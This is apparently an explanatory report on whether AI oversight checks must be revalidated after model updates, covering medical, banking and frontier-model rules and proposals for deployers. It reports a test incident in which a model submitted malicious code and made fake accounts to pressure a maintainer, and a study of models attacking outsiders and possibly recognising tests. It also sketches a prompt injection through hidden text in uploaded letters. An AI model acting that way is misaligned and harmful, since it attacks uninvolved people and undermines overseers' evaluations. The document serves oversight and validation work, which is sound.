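- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set beforehand.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

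Suppose the plan for the X-ray tool allows retraining. The maker can release a retrained model under the plan only if it finds at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed set of images and wrongly flags no more than 8% of the healthy ones. If the maker replaces the model with one from another company, the plan doesn't cover the change even if the new model passes both tests, because the plan lists only retraining. A plan could hardly cover "the latest model" either, since the maker has to describe each change specifically enough to test it.

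The vendor can therefore move the alias overnight only if the authorised plan covers the new model, the FDA has separately permitted it, or the change is too minor to need permission. It would be hard to argue that the change is that minor for a tool whose main purpose is reading X-rays. These rules put all the duties on the vendor and don't require the hospital to retest the device. The hospital depends on the vendor to say what has changed, and the FDA recommends that plans cover how the maker will tell users about updates.

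Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But a missed tumour can look like a radiologist's mistake, and a hospital that hasn't heard about an update has no reason to connect the missed tumour to it.

Even an update that passes the plan's tests can disrupt how radiologists work with the tool. The newer mammography AI that Larsen and colleagues studied would have passed a test based on the total number of cancers given the top score, even though some cancers that the older version gave that score no longer received it. A plan could deal with this by also limiting the number of cancers that the old version found but the new one misses.

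Hospital AI software that only schedules appointments or handles billing isn't a medical device, so the FDA's rules wouldn't stop its vendor from changing the model overnight.

### What US bank regulators expect

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main US guidance on banks' models until April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it. It recommended that banks validate material changes to their models and review each model at least once a year. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, the timing of validation and review depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often and how much it changes. The new guidance sets no fixed interval and doesn't list the changes that call for validation.

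Validation still generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, but it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that discovered the overnight switch the next morning could sensibly do the same until it had tested the new model.

The guidance also covers models from vendors. The regulators recognise that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and performance, and to keep comparing its output with what happens. This comparison is slow for loans, because if the new model approved riskier borrowers, the first missed payments might not appear for months. The approval rate could change within days, but it might also stay the same while different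 people got the loans.

The new guidance is weaker than its title suggests. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can act on unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance therefore applies to the lending tool if it runs on a conventional scoring model, but if it runs on a language model, the bank has to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

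One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the new guidance, that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. On November 4 it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI, following an executive order. The framework mainly covers the generative systems and agents that the April guidance leaves out.

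Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, describes what a bank may do before deployment and after a material change. The bank may document what the system is for, what it can access and when a person has to review its work, and reassess the risks. It may also reconsider privacy when the model or provider changes, and adapt its validation to models that a third party continuously updates. The framework doesn't require banks to do any of this, and a bank can reassess after a change only if it knows the model has changed.

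In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. A basic rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. On that basis, a tool that rejects applicants without a person's approval would probably warrant strict controls, and an examiner could reasonably ask how the bank learns about new versions. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that examiners already ask about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches during routine inspections.

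Ordinary lending law may put more pressure on the bank than either document. A US lender that rejects an applicant has to give the specific main reasons, at least on request. Suppose the old model relied mostly on income and the new one relies mostly on job history. If the bank's software still writes letters that cite low income, those letters may be wrong from the first day. The bank must give accurate reasons even if the vendor didn't tell it about the switch.

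### Developers of the largest models

Rules for companies that train the most powerful models focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons. They matter in the overnight case only if the alias now points to a new or heavily modified model from one of those companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk under the AI Act. The developer must update the report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. It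 must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed.

This is a clear trigger, but the report goes to the AI Office, and the bank would see a public summary at most. The AI Act separately requires model developers to keep technical documentation up to date for companies that build systems on their models. The bank's vendor would be entitled to that documentation, but the bank would be entitled to it only if it had built the tool itself.

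California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. These large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

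SB 53 largely lets developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but each large developer has to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides. A vendor that moves its alias from one existing model to another has nothing to publish under SB 53 if it didn't develop either model. A developer that does publish a report doesn't have to tell customers which aliases now lead to the new model.

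Capability is the main trigger in the developers' frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if those changes mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be fully assessed. One threshold was a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Small updates therefore added up. If each one raised effective compute by half, three would multiply it by 1.5³, or about 3.4, which is below the first threshold,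 but a fourth would bring the total to about 5.1 and require an assessment. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with one that relies more on periodic risk reports.

Any of those four updates could have changed the format of the lending tool's output or how it weighed an applicant's income. A fourfold threshold may be reasonable for catastrophic risks, which depend heavily on capability, but it is far too high for the bank's purposes. The bank also wouldn't learn much about its lending tool from an assessment of whether the model helps with biological weapons.

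The bank and the hospital can use their contracts to request the missing information. They could require the vendor to name the exact model version in every response, give notice before changing it, and keep the old version available while they test the new one. The vendor would need similar terms from its own model supplier, and large suppliers may offer only their standard notice periods. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. It could instead run the same test images every week and ask the vendor about any change in the results.

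## Must oversight be validated again after every update?

Most of these rules require new checks only when somebody judges a change significant. A stricter view is that a deployer should revalidate its oversight after every update, which means testing again, on the changed system, whether each check does its job. The argument runs:

1. A validation result is evidence about an oversight procedure and a model together.
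2. An update can change the behaviour that the result rested on.
3. Nobody can know whether it did without measuring.
4. Therefore every update requires revalidation.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. They show that a deployer that skips the test no longer has evidence that the check works, but not that regaining it is always worthwhile. A deployer might reasonably go without that evidence when little could go wrong. The premises also have weaknesses.

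### Permissions enforced outside the model

Filters, activation monitors, judges and reviewers all respond to what a particular model writes or computes, so a test of any of them is partly a test of that model. Permissions depend less on the model. Suppose the welfare office's assistant uses an account that can search the city's web pages and send emails but can't touch payments. If a tester logs in to the account and tries to change a payment, the payment system will block the change. It will do so whichever model is using the account, so the test result still holds after an update.

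The decision to grant a permission is more fragile, because it usually depends on a guess about what the model will do with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) guessed wrong in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had given the models it was testing open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what they were capable of. Anthropic's Mythos 5 then submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm seems to have resulted, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the testers had not anticipated behaviour of this "extent and severity".

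Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed this up for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They gave eight recent models 100 simulated security tasks and recorded how often each one attacked outsiders unconnected to the task. Mythos 5 attacked more often than the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than GPT-5.5. Greater capability may be part of the reason. When Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main explanation in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account, rather than the harm the attack would do. A permission that was safe only because the old model couldn't exploit it may therefore become dangerous after an update, even if its settings stay the same.

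An update may make a model more capable without changing its name. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. About a month after launch, a newer version under the same name completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

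The office can keep its old test of the payment system, but it should reconsider its list of permissions whenever the model becomes more capable. The old model may have only emailed forms to residents. A more capable one might try to help a tenant by emailing her landlord, and it could do so if its account can email anyone.

### How far a narrow update reaches

Plenty of evidence shows that updates can change a model's behaviour. The harder objection to validating oversight again after every update is that many updates are narrow. If a provider retrains a model to answer medical questions better, its housing advice would seem unaffected.

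Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested this on about 34,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. Before training each update, they recorded which questions it was supposed to affect. Afterwards they measured what they call leakage, the share of decisions that changed among all the other questions:

$$\lambda = \Pr\left[\text{old decision} \neq \text{new decision} \mid \text{question outside the declared scope}\right]$$

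When models were fine-tuned with adapters for a single field or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared scope. This is partly because the scope was small. One policy update was meant to affect 8.9% of the questions and changed 23.7% of the decisions on those questions. In a set of 1,000 questions, that is about 21 intended changes. If only 5% of the decisions on the other 911 questions changed, there would be 46 unintended ones.

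Overall scores hid most of this. After a medical update to a Qwen model, accuracy on non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points, but 9.9% of the non-medical decisions had changed, and 7.7% had switched between right and wrong. An office would have been wrong to skip its tests because the update was "only medical", even though the accuracy score would have seemed to support that decision.

Commercial providers may limit the unintended effects of their updates better than this. Usama and Qadir cut leakage three- to sevenfold for some kinds of update by also training the new model to repeat the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts. On one of two models, this reduced a small medical improvement. A deployer usually can't tell whether its provider did anything similar.

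A provider's general releases can also get worse in some areas. Anthropic reported mixed safety results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5. The newer model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

### Whether anyone can know without measuring

Duan's predictor can help a deployer decide which monitors to check first, but it can't show that any of them still works. Records of where training examples came from have the same limit. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) looks at organisations that train models on examples derived from a written policy and then amend the policy. In a controlled test with six amendments, such records narrowed 120 possible combinations of amendment and example to 56, of which 40 needed replacing. But leaving out one important link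 per amendment made all six updated sets fail an independent check, even though the records still looked consistent.

The office's list of what depends on the model could fail in the same way if nobody had written down the `urgency` field.

So the office does have to measure, but this can take much less work than revalidating everything. It could run a few hundred saved questions through the old and new models in an afternoon, count the changed outcomes, and decide how much more to test. Usama and Qadir's method works roughly like this and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For their better-contained updates, a few hundred to a few thousand questions were enough to confirm that the update had changed no more than 5% of the decisions outside its scope. Testers can check the results as often as they like without raising the risk of a false pass.

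The method works only for decisions, such as choosing an option. In open-ended chat, processing the same questions in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, even though the model was unchanged. No update passed in that setting. The office could use the method to check whether the assistant answers a question or refers it, but not to check the advice it gives.

Repeating the same test may not be enough either, because newer models more often say they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's later models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test.

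### Changes nobody announces

Updates include changes that the deployer never hears about, such as a serving fault or a switch to a quantized copy. The deployer can't time a test to a change it doesn't know about, so for these changes it has to test on a schedule. Chishti and colleagues list detecting and explaining such changes as an open problem when providers reveal little.

Testing on a regular schedule limits the harm from a silent change. Suppose the assistant gives 100 bad answers a month, and a silent change cuts the judge's catch rate from 90% to 60%. Thirty more bad answers would get through each month, or about seven a week. If a weekly test found the problem, about seven residents would be affected, compared with 120 if the office tested only after announced updates and the next one came four months later. A weekly test has to be small, though, so it will miss lesser changes.

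### What a full retest costs

Whether a retest is worthwhile depends on how likely the update is to have broken something, how much harm would follow before anyone noticed, and how much work the test takes. Suppose a full retest takes 60 hours of caseworkers' time and an undetected failure would let 120 bad answers through. If the update has a 5% chance of causing that failure, skipping the test would let through six bad answers on average, so retesting takes ten hours for each bad answer it prevents. At a 1% chance, it takes 50 hours for each.

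The retest may be a better use of 60 hours than the alternatives. It would prevent 1.2 bad answers on average, or one for every 50 hours of work. In the same 60 hours, caseworkers could read 360 more conversations at ten minutes each. About ten bad answers get through in every 10,000 conversations when the judge is working normally, so the caseworkers would find 0.36 of one on average. On these invented figures, the retest prevents more bad answers than extra reading would find whenever the chance of a failure is above about 0.3%.

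Frequent updates are a bigger problem. An office that did this after weekly changes would need one and a half full-time caseworkers just for testing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that requiring full process for every minor adjustment would freeze government agencies' use of AI. Refusing updates doesn't solve the problem, because a model that never changes gradually stops fitting the conditions it works in (Ferrario and Hatherley, *Update Opacity*, 2026). Testing can also delay an update that fixes a known danger.

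The argument therefore supports a weaker requirement than the one in its conclusion. A deployer should run some tests after every update it knows about and at regular intervals between updates, then decide how much more to test based on the results and the stakes. People who accept this still disagree about what should happen while the tests are running.

### Four positions

The strictest proposal, in *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), is for banks that use AI agents. When the model behind an agent changes version, the bank immediately suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and reruns the tests. The agent returns only after it passes. The bank can't waive this for agents in the upper two of three risk tiers; the paper leaves this open for the lowest tier. The main reason given is that a monitor still using the old model's baseline may raise false alarms or, worse,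 give a false sense of coverage. Suspension also replaces a possible silent failure with an outage that people notice.

The tests would take a manageable amount of work. Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500, 200 or 50 samples of an agent's reasoning, depending on the agent's tier, and people have to label a tenth of them. In their example of a bank with 17 agents, an update to a model shared by all the agents would require 3,550 samples and 355 labels, or about 60 hours of work at ten minutes a label. Having all the agents out of service together would be a greater burden. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework only in a simulation with synthetic data, which did not include a change of model version.

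Whether suspension is compulsory can also depend on a fine judgement. An agent's risk score is

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,T$$

where I is the possible harm from 1 to 10, A is the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5, and T reflects the tools it can use. Suppose the welfare office scored its assistant at 4 for autonomy, because staff review only the exceptions, and at 3 for tools. A harm score of 5 would give 13.2, below the cut-off of 15.2 for the middle tier. A harm score of 6 would give 15.6 and make suspension compulsory. An office that dreads outages has an obvious reason to choose 5.

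*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) is a little less strict. It treats permission to operate as lasting only while the system stays within its approved scope, so a change within that scope wouldn't suspend the permission.

More authors would scale the tests to the change and the risk. Aviation has a well-developed way of doing this in DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft software. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that a tool keeps its approval if nothing has changed. If only its operating environment has changed, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant has to requalify it, but an impact analysis decides which parts of the old approval still hold. What matters is whether the change affects what the tool's output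 is evidence for, not how large the change is.

Other proposals differ mostly in how they draw the line:

- *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, would allow targeted tests for minor changes and may require a new evaluation when core behaviour changes.
- *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) would have institutions name the triggers in advance, such as a new model or a new patient population, and say who can suspend use.
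- *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would act on "material" changes, which significantly affect the outcomes, the reasoning or the people concerned.
- Ferrario and Hatherley sort systems into levels, and a system needs attention when it crosses a boundary. With a boundary at 90% accuracy, a fall from 95% to 91% wouldn't count. They would still tell users about changes within a level that affect how far to rely on the system, but not about every change, because users would be overloaded.

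Scaling puts the effort where the harm would be greatest, but somebody has to judge whether a change matters before testing it, and an update that looks minor can have wide effects. DO-330 deals with this better than most because approval lapses by default and the applicant has to show that it still holds. A deployer with only a provider's release notes could rarely show that, so in practice it would need a quick comparison of the old and new models after each update.

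Continuous monitoring avoids the judgement. Zhou describes validation as a continuous process rather than a one-time check. This is the only position that deals directly with unannounced changes. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests storing the model's range of responses to fixed prompts and comparing later responses with either the previous period's or the original ones. Comparison with the previous period can miss gradual change. If 2% of outcomes changed each month and the alarm was set at 5%, a month-to-month comparison would never set it off, but after a year more than 20% of the outcomes could differ from those the office had validated.

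Monitoring finds a failure only after residents have received the bad answers, however, and it may never find a rare one.

The remaining option is to rely less on the model. AISI (2026) concluded from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to industrial equipment, using a separate validator to decide whether to accept the model's output. If the validator is sound, switching to a worse model mostly leads to more rejected outputs.

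But permission settings can't stop an assistant from giving bad advice. The office could have an ordinary program calculate entitlement from the city's rules and leave the model to ask the questions and explain the result, but the model could still enter the wrong income. In addition to its validator, the tutorial recommends pinning the model version and replaying recorded faults as a test after every update.

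### Four hard cases

The positions lead to different actions when the welfare office faces an actual change:

| Change | Suspend until revalidated | Scale the tests | Monitor continuously | Rely less on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Switch off, if the host announces it | Test close calls and thresholds | Compare answers weekly, and perhaps miss it | Leave the controls as they are |
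| Urgent safety patch | Install it, but stay offline until it passes | Run a short test, install it, finish testing later | Install it and watch closely | Block the dangerous input |
| Two weeks' notice of retirement | Go offline at shutdown if the tests aren't finished | Test the most harmful failures first | Save the old model's answers as a baseline | Limit the assistant to routine questions |
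| Vendor swap | Keep the old model until the new one passes | Revalidate nearly everything | Build a new baseline | Review every permission |

**A quantized copy** needs the least revalidation. Quantization barely affected the accuracy of Duan's monitors. Usama and Qadir prove that if an update moves the log probability of each option by at most δ, it can change the model's choice only where the top two options' log probabilities were within 2δ of each other, which suggests looking for problems there. If δ is 0.05, the choice could flip on a question where the old model gave "refer" 52% and "answer" 48%, because their log probabilities differ by about 0.08, which is less than 0.1. It couldn't flip at 60% and 40%, where the difference is about 0.41.

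Whenever the host changes how it stores the model, the office can run a saved set of these close calls along with the prompts for resetting its monitor's threshold. Going offline for such a change would be disproportionate. If the host doesn't announce the change, the suspension rule wouldn't be triggered anyway, and the office would have to run the same small test on a schedule.

**An urgent safety patch** can be dangerous to delay. Suppose hidden text in uploaded letters makes the assistant reveal another resident's details once a day. Testing the patch for two weeks before installing it would expose 14 people. If the patch has a 10% chance of weakening the judge as before, which would let through about one more bad answer a day, installing it untested would add an average of 1.4 bad answers over the same two weeks. Unless a bad answer is more than ten times as harmful as a leaked file,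 the office should install the patch first and test it afterwards.

Suspension would prevent both harms, but about 4,700 conversations would go unanswered or fall to staff. The office can do better by switching off uploads at once, which closes the hole without changing the model. It can then spend a day or two testing the patch, starting with the activation monitor, because safety training disturbed the threshold far more than general training did in Shire and Kim's experiment. Caseworkers can read extra conversations until the remaining tests are finished. If the provider installs the patch without asking, the office can't choose the order of these steps, but it can still switch off uploads and run the tests.

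OpenAI may give only two weeks' notice for preview models, so the office could avoid this case by not building a public service on one. If it already has, it should start by saving the old model's answers and activations.

The office won't have time to test everything. Reading 3,000 ordinary answers to find 30 bad ones would, at ten minutes each, occupy six caseworkers full-time for the two weeks. If they chose questions hard enough for the new model to get one in ten wrong, they would need only 300 answers, which would take about 50 hours. That is enough to detect a large drop in the judge's performance, but not a small one. The office should spend the time on failures that could cost someone a home or an income. When the old model is retired, staff should handle any kind of question the office hasn't tested. This applies the suspension rule to parts of the service instead of all of it,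 and seems the best compromise.

A vendor swap is the largest change but in some ways the easiest to handle, because the office chooses the date. The old model can keep answering residents while staff test the new one, so a strict revalidation rule doesn't interrupt service. Monitoring would be little help at first, because so many answers would differ from the old baseline that the alarm would go off whether or not anything was wrong.

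The test of the payment system would still apply, as would most of the evidence for a filter that reads residents' questions. The office would have to rebuild or transfer the activation monitor, and test the prompt, the refusals and the judge's cut-off on the new model's answers. If the new model is better at using tools, the office should also limit the email account to residents' addresses before the switch.
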